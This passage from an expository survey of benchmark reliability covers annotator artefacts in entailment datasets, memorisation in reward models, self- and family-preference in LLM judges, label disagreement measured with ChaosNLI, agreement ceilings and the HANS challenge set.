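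The same kind of check could be run on the Focus subset of RewardBench 2. Its rejected answers come from models given altered system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. These instructions could leave a recognisable style in the answers, as SNLI's guidelines did in the hypotheses. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes each item outside the benchmark's section on ties as having one chosen and three rejected responses, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Training a classifier on the responses to some prompts and testing it on the responses to others would show how far above 25% one can get without reading the prompt. Repeating the test with function words alone would help separate differences in style from differences in quality.

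## Data that carry the mark of their annotators and source models

Many cues in SNLI came from habits common among workers, such as using "nobody" in false captions. Workers also have individual habits. If one person writes a large part of a dataset, a system can learn that person's wording and use it to guess labels. This is an example of an *annotator effect*, in which the data or a model's score depends on who wrote or labelled the examples.

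An annotator's habits do not cancel out as a dataset grows, because the same person keeps adding examples. Random label noise, such as a worker clicking "contradiction" when they meant "neutral", has no pattern and so largely cancels out over many labels. Annotator effects also differ from legitimate disagreement, in which careful readers choose different labels for good reasons, because an annotator's habits can reveal even labels that everyone agrees on. The labels alone are often not enough to distinguish the three. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *You Are What You Annotate* that there is no easy way to tell whether someone chose a label by mistake or for subjective reasons.

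### How few workers wrote most of the examples

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for annotator effects in three datasets for which workers wrote full sentences. These were MultiNLI, without its mismatched genres, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science facts and CommonsenseQA on everyday knowledge. All the accuracy figures below are for BERT.

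| | MultiNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Annotators | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Share written by the five most productive | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Accuracy without annotator identity | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with annotator identity | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Change in accuracy on new annotators, in points (five groups) | −4.6 to +2.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

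In the first experiment, the researchers added a code to each example to identify the worker who wrote it. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the rise on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. Each MultiNLI worker wrote about as many hypotheses for one label as for another, so the code alone is almost no help in predicting the label. It can improve accuracy only by helping the model interpret that worker's wording.

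Adding annotator codes to the text can lower a model's accuracy. When Deng and colleagues did this with a hate-speech dataset, one model's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 64.8%. The dataset's annotators had labelled existing texts rather than written their own, and each had labelled only about 60 on average. Accuracy improved on six of the eight datasets in the study when the model instead learned a numerical representation of each annotator or of that person's past labels. Annotator identity can therefore carry useful information that a model cannot extract from a code alone.

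A model may not need the code if the writing reveals who the worker is. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the five most productive workers in each dataset and scored it with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The scores were 0.76 to 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA workers, 0.8 for the worker who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 for all five MultiNLI workers.

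### Why a random split hides the problem

Researchers usually split a dataset into training and test examples at random. Suppose four workers each write 100 hypotheses, half true and half false. Ana puts "sleeping" in all her false ones, Ben uses "alone", Carla "indoors" and Dev "yesterday", and none of these words appears in a true hypothesis. A model trained on these data can solve 60% of the items by comparing premise and hypothesis, and it relies on the four words for the rest.

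A random split puts about 80 of each worker's examples in training and 20 in the test. The model sees all four habits during training, so it labels every test item correctly and scores 100%. If the researchers train on Ana, Ben and Carla and test on Dev, the model never learns what "yesterday" signals. It works out 60 of Dev's 100 items, guesses on the other 40 and gets about 20 of those right, for a score of 80%. The random split therefore overstates the model's accuracy on new writers by 20 points.

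Geva and colleagues made the same comparison with real workers. In each dataset, they chose five groups of five less productive workers. For each group, they trained BERT on everyone else's examples, tested it on the group's, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was at least 12 points lower for every group. On CommonsenseQA it was lower for two groups and higher for three, but it varied so much between runs that these differences mean little. On MultiNLI it was lower for three groups, by 4.6 points at most.

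Such a drop could also occur because the new workers write harder questions. To check this, the researchers tested BERT on each of the five most productive workers, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that worker's examples into training while keeping the training set the same size. If the examples were just hard, seeing a few more of them should not help much. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for all five workers, so much of the difficulty there came from the workers' unfamiliar habits. Accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed.

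The evidence is therefore weakest for MultiNLI, the only entailment dataset of the three. Geva and colleagues suggest that models trained on it were less sensitive to any one annotator because the dataset is large and its annotators shared the work more evenly. They recommend that test sets come from workers who wrote none of the training data. MultiNLI's mismatched set does not meet this condition, since only its genres are new.

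### What reward models memorise

The preference data used to train reward models can carry marks of both the people who chose between responses and the language models that wrote them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for both kinds of mark in two collections of conversations. PRISM has about 1,400 users and 57,900 preference pairs, with responses from 21 language models. They used the English part of Community, which has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs, with every response written by Llama 3.3 70B.

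To find out what a reward model memorises, the researchers trained the same model on 25 different subsets of each collection. Every pair was in the training data for 20 of these runs and left out of the other five. They held out whole users, so a left-out pair always came from someone whose choices the model had never seen. The *counterfactual memorization* of a pair is then

average probability given to the user's choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not

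If the model gives the user's choice a probability of 0.95 after training with the pair and 0.60 after training without it, the pair's score is 0.35, and the model evidently had to memorise it. A pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93 scores only 0.02, because what the model learned from other pairs was almost enough to predict the choice. The researchers then trained a small network to predict these scores from features of each pair, such as length, politeness and information about the user, and calculated how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

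In PRISM, the most important feature was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models ranked the 21 models in nearly the same order as the users did. That is partly justified, since some models write better answers. But when a user had preferred the answer from a less popular model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. They had learned a general preference for certain models' style and memorised the exceptions.

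The choices of Community users with no more than secondary education were especially hard to predict from other people's choices. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's makers organised to reach people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or conversation topics, so they concluded that the models had memorised an artefact of how the data were collected. This cannot be confirmed from the data, because wave and education overlap almost completely, and these users may have had different preferences.

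Training also had a large effect on easy pairs, where users clearly preferred one response. When the reward model had trained on a pair, it gave the preferred response more probability the larger the difference between the user's ratings. The difference had little effect on pairs left out of training. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would instead learn general rules for obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones. For PRISM, part of this result may come from the training formula, which used the rating differences directly. Community's formula did not use them, yet an estimate of how clear the preference was had the largest influence there too.

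The experiment has several limits. The main reward models had only 1 billion parameters, and the researchers adjusted about 2% of them using LoRA, which needs less compute than full training and tends to memorise less. A smaller check with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but many reward models are far larger. The models also trained for three passes through the data even though they were most accurate after one, which probably increased memorisation. Their final accuracy was 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community. Five runs without each pair give only a rough estimate for that pair, and the links between features and memorisation may not be causal.

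Even with users held out, the same 21 models wrote responses on both sides of each PRISM split. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that benchmarks hold out response models as well as groups of users. In the first RewardBench, for example, a reward model that had learned to prefer the style of strong models could get the easy chat items right without judging the content, because those items paired a strong model's response with a weak model's.

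### A hypothesis about raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that preference data could also depend on the raters' condition when they made their choices. People who spend weeks rating distressing material might come to prefer responses that comfort the user immediately and at length. The paper presents no direct evidence of this. Its indirect evidence comes mostly from reports of heavy workloads, disturbing material and little psychological support in content moderation.

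Collecting more data would not remove such a bias. Suppose that raters choose a comforting response over a practical one 50% of the time in normal conditions and 65% of the time under strain, and that they make a fifth of their judgments under strain. The overall share is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53%. Collecting more labels in the same conditions would only make the estimate of 53% more precise. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to this share would score the comforting response about 0.12 higher, although the two would score equally without strain.

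Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If raters work in groups of *n* and the correlation between judgments within a group is *r*, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 are equivalent to about 48 independent raters (1,000 / 20.9). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations because nobody has measured the correlation among raters of this kind.

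The audit method compares models on 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety requests. It measures features such as how early a response acknowledges the user's feelings and how much it reassures before offering practical help. Under the hypothesis, models affected by strained raters should differ from others mainly on the distressing prompts. Such a pattern could have other causes, including a company's deliberate choice of tone. A direct test would need records of what each rater saw and chose over time, or an experiment that varied raters' working conditions.

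If the hypothesis is right, an ordinary evaluation could miss the bias for the same reason that a random split misses a worker's habits. A reward model tested on held-out choices by the same strained raters would score well for reproducing the shift in their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that a language model that had acquired the bias could spread it by labeling preference data, without further human involvement.

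### Judges that grade their own answers

The language models that write a judge benchmark's responses, and sometimes propose its labels, may be among the judges it ranks or closely related to them. A judge can therefore gain an advantage by resembling the model that wrote or labelled the data. Entailment systems could not gain this advantage on SNLI, because it was written by human workers who were not themselves evaluated on it.

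*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines *self-preference* as a model rating its own texts above others that people consider equally good. It reports that the models better at recognising their own writing showed more self-preference.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference in eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked the eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. To avoid mistaking a good answer for a biased judge, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

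self-preference = average rank given by the other seven judges − rank given by the answer's own model

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the model's self-preference for that answer is +2. Self-preference averaged +1.22 places across all judges and was positive for every judge, from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting how often each judge ranked its own answers above competing ones would have been misleading. Qwen 3.8 27B did so only 18.8% of the time because its answers were weak, but it still placed them higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 did so 99.4% of the time, but the panel as a whole also ranked its answers first.

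The average was about the same (+1.26) when the researchers removed the list of grading criteria. It fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15 on the questions used for that comparison, when they told the judges who had written each answer, so the effect does not seem to depend on seeing a familiar name. But doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study cannot show whether a judge or the rest of the panel was right when they disagreed.

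### Preference for relatives

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges also favour related models. Judges from four families of openly available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from the same four families, but no judge saw its own output. The gap between how often a judge chose its own family and how often it chose the others mostly reflected the quality of the answers. This gap was 16.0 percentage points for the Qwen judge, which made it look strongly biased, and −0.4 for the Yi judge, which made it look neutral, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

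When different judges were compared on the same family's answers, all four families received more support from the related judge than from the others. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

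Awuni and colleagues also collected human verdicts on 400 pairs. Accounting for these verdicts did not reduce the judges' estimated preference for text from their own model family, but the two annotators agreed on only 266 pairs, so the check could have missed small differences in quality. Familiar wording may explain part of the preference. The judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family, and adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, and a smaller family effect remained.

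Only some judges favour models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured a smaller Gemma model by 3.8 points more than the other judges did, and a Llama judge favoured a Llama model by 2.6 points more. A Qwen judge, however, was 2.8 points less favourable to a Qwen model than the other judges were. Qwen judges did show a clear family preference in Awuni and colleagues' study, so the size and direction of the effect may depend on the task and model versions.

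### How much of the preference is earned

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. In pairs with only one correct answer, when the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own, they were right more than 95% of the time in mathematics and between 81% and 89% of the time on the other two tasks.

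These percentages are less reassuring than they seem. If a model is right in 95% of such pairs, a judge that always chose its own answer would be correct 95% of the time. Cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right are more revealing. In these, Qwen 2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions.

Even that may not be a preference for its own work, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B judged poorly but showed no sign of self-preference. It gave its own wrong answers a 32.9% chance of being the better one, and gave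 other models' wrong answers a chance 4.7 points higher.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded this baseline. That excess was substantial for some judges. On factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B assigned its own wrong answers a probability of 65.4%, 23.3 points more than it assigned other models' wrong answers. Chen and colleagues had found that judges made fewer such errors if they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Measured against the new baseline, reasoning reduced bias in some judges but increased it in others, including several Qwen models.

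Ansari and colleagues had different judges evaluate the same answer, so their measure includes cases in which a model holds a false belief, writes it down and then approves of it. Roytburg and colleagues removed that kind of error by keeping the same judge and changing the answer. If the substitute answer came from a related model, this may also have removed some of the judge's preference for related models. Separating false belief from preference matters when a benchmark is used to diagnose a judge, but either can make the judge choose a worse answer.

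### Preferences passed on through training data

A judge can also favour a model from a different family if that model was trained on the judge's writing. Li, Sun and colleagues call this *preference leakage* in their 2025 paper of the same name. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against one another.

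The leakage score compares two judges and their students. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the student's average is 50%. Its win rate under its own judge is 20% above that average, so the leakage score is 20%. Averaged over two sets of questions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with one type of student and 27.9% with the other. The scores for Llama and Gemini were 16.4% and 21.9%, and those for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero.

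Every high score involved Gemini, so the effect may depend heavily on one judge or its students. The scores near zero do not prove that GPT-4o and Llama were neutral, because two judges with the same bias would also agree with each other. Li and colleagues count two models as related if they are the same model or belong to the same family, or if one is built from the other or trained on its output. Outsiders can usually identify a model's family from its name, but they often cannot tell whether one model was trained on another's output, because most developers do not disclose their training data.

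Taking both responses in a pair from the same model, as Community and *Personalized RewardBench* do, reduces the problem. A judge then cannot choose between them by recognising which model wrote them, though a model that labels the pairs can still pass on its own preferences. Benchmark makers could also apply Geva and colleagues' idea of separating annotators, by reporting each judge's accuracy with and without the items written or labelled by models known to be related to it. If a judge did much worse without those items, its rank might be partly due to its resemblance to those models, but the comparison would be fair only if the remaining items were equally difficult.

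## Disagreement over the right label

Even when competent readers would choose different labels for an item, a benchmark has only one official answer and counts the others as errors. SNLI's gold labels needed just three votes out of five. If 60% of all readers would call a pair entailment and 40% would call it neutral, five readers picked at random will produce a majority for neutral about 32% of the time. The gold label records whichever side happened to win, and looks the same as a label that all readers would choose.

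Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, and the rest comes from readers who understand the sentences differently. Collecting more votes measures the second kind more precisely but does not resolve it. Two studies of entailment data collected enough judgments per pair to distinguish the two kinds.

### Fifty readers for each pair

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the second RTE challenge, and showed each pair to 50 workers. The workers moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", with the middle for hypotheses that the premise leaves open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's and rescaled the remaining ratings, because people use sliders differently. That left 496 pairs with an average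 of 39 ratings each.

If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form one bell curve around the true answer, with a wider curve for a harder pair. If people interpret the pair in two different ways, the ratings should have two peaks. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings, fitted both a single curve and a mixture of curves to the rest, and checked which predicted the ten better. Most pairs needed only one curve, but for 20% of pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the total weight. The mixtures rarely predicted the held-out ratings worse than the single curve, so the extra peaks were not due to chance in the sample.

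The disagreements were often about the meaning of a word. Readers differed on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and on whether an event must have happened if someone "confesses that" it did.

An exploratory part of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study gives no sign that more context reduces disagreement. They took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced one word in each, and collected ratings for the two words alone, for the two sentences, and for the sentences with a full paragraph of context. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain a wider spread but not separate humps. The evidence for separate humps also grew from words to sentences, then stayed about the same for paragraphs.

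Stricter guidelines would probably reduce disagreement. For example, a benchmark maker could tell annotators that "confess" always implies truth. But the RTE organisers had defined entailment by what people would typically infer, and a dataset labelled under the "confess" rule would measure agreement with that rule instead.

### A hundred labels on contested items

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the original three labels and collected 100 new votes per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, draws on the development sets of SNLI and MultiNLI, and on αNLI, a test in which readers choose the more likely explanation of how one event led to another. They took only items from SNLI and MultiNLI on which exactly three of the five original votes matched.

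The researchers wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not use it to identify careless workers. Instead, they tested workers on other items for which more than 95% of people had given the same answer. Workers had to label five of these correctly before starting, and about 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MultiNLI work failed. One in ten later items was a hidden check of the same kind, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%.

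| Source | Items relabelled | Majority changed | Changed items as a share of the full development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 1,599 | 31.8% | 5.1% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The high rates for SNLI and MultiNLI apply only to items chosen because their labels were contested. The last column gives a better estimate for the whole benchmark, but it assumes that the majority label would not have changed for any of the items left out.

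Some of the changes look like corrections. One SNLI premise describes a woman wearing headphones on a bench, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five votes were for entailment, but 93 of the new 100 were for neutral. In another item, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The new votes split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral, so collecting more would not produce a meaningful winner.

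Nie and colleagues then sorted the items by how divided the votes were and tested several models, including BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, where some models did worse than always choosing the most common label. Contested pairs may be harder to understand, but accuracy would fall on them even for a model that had learned exactly how people read the sentences, because when readers split 51 to 49 it has little basis for choosing the official answer. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that a much larger model's remaining errors on MultiNLI were also mostly on items that divide people.

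### Comparing a model's probabilities with people's votes

One alternative to a single gold label is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the labels with the shares of people who chose them. Nie and colleagues did this with a measure based on *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. To calculate it, one averages the two distributions, measures how far each lies from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. If p is the distribution of human votes, q is the model's and m = (p + q)/2, then

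JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

KL(p ‖ m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence sums, over all the labels, how much more or less likely each label is under the first distribution than under the second. ChaosNLI's scores are Jensen-Shannon distances, which are the square roots of the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. With natural logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.83 for distributions with no label in common.

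For the parachute item, p is 50% entailment and 50% neutral. If a model is certain of entailment, m is 75% entailment and 25% neutral. The two KL terms are then 0.144 and 0.288, and the distance is the square root of their mean, 0.216, which is 0.46. A model that split its probability equally between the two labels would have a distance of zero.

On the SNLI items, the best model's average distance from the human votes was 0.220, compared with 0.061 for a second group of 100 people whom the researchers recruited for a sample of the items. On the MultiNLI items, the second group's distance was 0.070, and no model beat the 0.302 that results from giving every label the same probability. Even RoBERTa-large, the most accurate model on the MultiNLI items, had a distance of 0.311.

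Part of the gap is unsurprising, since the models were trained on single labels rather than split votes. Newer models come closer. Madaan and colleagues found that the divergence fell with model size and further training, but remained well above that between two groups of people. ChaosNLI is still in use, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) includes it in work on training language models with ambiguous labels.

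### What "human-level agreement" can mean

Developers often call a judge human-level if it agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Two people picked at random both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. A judge that always chooses A agrees with a random person 60% of the time. It scores eight points above the human figure because it never chooses the minority answer, while people sometimes do. No judge can score higher than 60% on this item, a limit called the item's *agreement ceiling*.

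A judge can also match the human agreement rate while doing badly on contested items. In a benchmark where half the items divide people 95 to 5 and the other half 60 to 40, two random people would agree on 71% of the items, and the ceiling for a judge would be 77.5%. A judge that always picks the popular answer on the clear items but picks the unpopular one on five-eighths of the contested items would also agree with a random person 71% of the time. On the contested items, where a second opinion would be most useful, it would agree with a random person only 47.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

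The human agreement rate limits where the ceiling can be. If two random people agree on a share r of two-way choices, the ceiling lies between r and (1 + √(2r − 1))/2. It equals r if every item is either unanimous or evenly split, and reaches the higher value if the majority is the same size on every item. For r = 0.52, the higher value is 60%, as in the first example.

In MT-Bench, people agreed with one another on 81% of first-turn votes without ties, so the highest agreement a judge could reach with them is between 81% and 89%. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85%, so it may have done about as well as any judge could, or it may have fallen several points short. Zheng and colleagues recognised that a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, and gave the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees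 with two of the three people.

They therefore also compared individual votes with the majority vote on the same question. Excluding ties, the two matched 90% of the time, slightly above the range calculated here, probably because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. Including ties, individuals matched the majority 81% of the time. GPT-4 matched individuals 66% of the time, slightly more often than two people matched each other on average (63%), but well below the estimated ceiling. These percentages come from overlapping but different sets of votes, so the gaps are approximate.

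When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Many evidently thought both verdicts were defensible. But they read an argument for only one side, so some may have been persuaded by a confident explanation that was wrong.

ChaosNLI shows that a human baseline can mislead when the gold labels are unreliable. On its MultiNLI items, RoBERTa-large matched the original gold labels 67.4% of the time. The majority label from the second group of 100 people matched them 66% of the time on a sample of 200 items, so the model appeared to equal the group. Against the new majority labels, the model scored 63.5% and the group scored 86%.

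### Why people prefer different responses

In entailment, disagreement usually concerns what a sentence means, whereas people comparing two responses can agree on what both say and still prefer different ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted the causes by hand, using 100 contested examples from each of two preference datasets. One cause is length. Preference data lean towards longer responses overall, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Other causes are formatting, taste in creative work, and requests that could come from users with different backgrounds and goals. Annotators also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better, so even a safety benchmark that labels refusal as correct may reflect only some annotators' preferences.

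Disagreement can also arise because annotators rank the same principles differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A response can list possible illnesses accurately, send the user to a doctor or offer reassurance. An annotator who puts accuracy first will choose differently from one who puts calming the user first, and the recorded choice does not include the reason. The paper also found that annotators in two safety datasets often made such choices arbitrarily. Preference data, like entailment data, therefore contain both principled disagreement and noise.

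A reward model can, in principle, represent how divided people are over two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference for one response corresponds to a score lead of 0.41, and a 95% preference to a lead of 2.94. But if developers replace the votes with a majority label before training, both cases get the same label, and the training loss keeps falling as either lead grows. Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the majority, since it gives full credit for agreeing with 60% of people and none for agreeing with 40%.

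### Validating a judge when several ratings are defensible

Asking people for a single verdict can create a majority that does not reflect their opinions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *forced choice*, in which a rater picks one option, from a *response set*, in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. The paper calls a rating task *indeterminate* if more than one rating can be correct.

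Suppose raters must say whether a comment is toxic, and 20% of them think only Yes is reasonable, 30% think only No is, and 50% accept either answer. If the last group always answers No when forced to choose, 80% of the answers are No. If it always answers Yes, 70% are Yes, so the gold label changes even though no rater's opinion has. A judge that answers Yes when the gold label is No would be marked wrong, even though 70% of the raters consider Yes acceptable.

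Guerdan and colleagues express this as

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ gives the share of raters who would settle on each response set after careful thought, E describes how often inattention changes a rater's set, and F describes how raters pick one option from their set. The researchers can observe only O, the forced choices. Ordinary agreement scores compare judges with O, although θ better records what people find acceptable.

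The difference can change which judge a developer selects. The researchers had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments from an existing dataset. The model selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that accounts for multiple acceptable answers. That figure comes from one dataset and one kind of judgment. The method also assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate and resolve their doubts in the same way, which is unlikely if some are more sensitive to insults than others. Collecting response sets directly would avoid the need to guess F, as would adding a Maybe option with clear instructions to choose it whenever both Yes and No are reasonable.

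### People who change their own minds

Even a benchmark built for one user would have a ceiling below 100% if that user's choices vary. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 87 people compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to stored information about the person and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

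When the ten participants judged the answers again, they preferred the same one in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers also counted a switch to "about the same" as a change, so the other 32% were not all reversals. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, which is doubtful with only ten people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%.

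Agreement between one person's choices on two occasions can be calculated in the same way as agreement between two people. Leaving ties aside, someone who picks their favourite answer in each pair 80% of the time will repeat a choice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A judge that always picked this person's favourite would match 80% of their choices. If the person instead had the same 68% repeat rate because they were certain about some pairs and indifferent about the rest, the highest match rate a judge could expect could be as low as 68%.

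Because the weaker preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs. It predicted 72.8% of the choices, compared with 59.6% for an LLM judge without special training. The repeat rate of 73.9% for those pairs suggests that the highest achievable accuracy is between 74% and 85%. The reward model may be close to that limit, but people's inconsistency can't explain all of the LLM judge's errors.

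### Scoring answers that are equally good

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 has 102 prompts with several right answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones. A benchmark that allows only one chosen response would have to label red as better than green, or the reverse, and would penalise a reward model that scored them the other way.

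Malik and colleagues instead combine two requirements. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between the correct and incorrect groups must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6, blue 4.2 and the incorrect answer brown 2.0. The correct answers differ by at most 0.8 and lead brown by at least 2.2, so the model meets both requirements. With scores of 9, 4, 3 and 2, it would still place every correct colour above brown but would fail the second requirement, because red leads blue by 6 points and blue leads brown by only 1. In reinforcement learning, such scores would push a language model more strongly towards always answering "red" than away from wrong answers.

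The Ties subset measures something that ordinary accuracy misses. In the RewardBench 2 paper, the reward model with the highest overall score got 81.2% on Ties, while the third-place model got 90.6%. But the subset covers only the easiest kind of disagreement, in which everyone accepts all the listed answers. It doesn't include cases such as a response that 60% of people like and 40% dislike, where the difference in scores should depend on the vote.

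### Tasks with checkable answers

The strongest objection is that many judge benchmarks do not depend on opinion. If 40% of voters prefer a solution with an arithmetic error, a judge should not copy them. A program can run code against tests, compare a final number with the correct one, or confirm that an answer avoids the letter "u". Malik and colleagues chose tasks with right and wrong answers partly because they did not want to impose subjective preferences on reward models.

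The reply holds for the property the program checks, but that property may not determine which response is better. For the precise-instruction items in RewardBench 2, the researchers could not say in general whether a poor answer that obeys a constraint should beat a good answer that breaks it. They reduced the problem by using responses from a single model for each prompt and removing constraints that badly damaged the writing, such as one requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. In mathematics, real users' questions led to answers with different units and rounding, and the researchers had to check every item by hand. Even a perfect check of correctness cannot settle which of two correct proofs is better when one reader wants every step and another wants only the main idea.

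Mathematics and precise instructions also make up only 343 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts. For factual questions, the researchers used two language models to check the labels and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the models disagreed. For safety, they left out whole categories of request where people disagree about what a model should do, including subjective matters and underspecified questions. As with the first RTE challenge, which also kept only the clear cases, a high score may not carry over to real use, because users will still send a judge the kinds of request that the benchmark left out.

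## Accuracy that does not survive small changes

A judge can score well on items with undisputed labels and still fail on nearly identical ones. A reward model that correctly ranks two solutions to a mathematics problem should rank them the same way after someone moves the final answer to a separate line. *Robustness* means keeping the right verdict when the input changes in ways that should not affect the verdict, or when a familiar cue stops being reliable.

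Researchers check the two halves of this definition with different tests. An *invariance test* alters an item without changing which answer is right, for example by rewording both responses. A *challenge set* contains items for which a usually helpful cue points to the wrong answer. If a judge favours long responses, and the better responses in its benchmark are usually longer, rewording both responses would not expose this bias, but pairs in which the wrong answer is longer would. With two possible verdicts, a score far below 50% on a challenge set suggests that the judge is relying on the cue.

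### Three shortcuts based on shared words

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, a challenge set for entailment. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI were comparing words and ignoring sentence structure. Such a model would correctly infer from "The judge was paid by the actor" that the actor paid the judge, because the premise contains all the important words of the hypothesis. It would wrongly infer the same thing from "The actor was paid by the judge".

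HANS tests three versions of this shortcut. The last two columns give BERT's accuracy on pairs where the shortcut leads to the right label and on pairs where it leads to the wrong one.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Premise and hypothesis for which it fails | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
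| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

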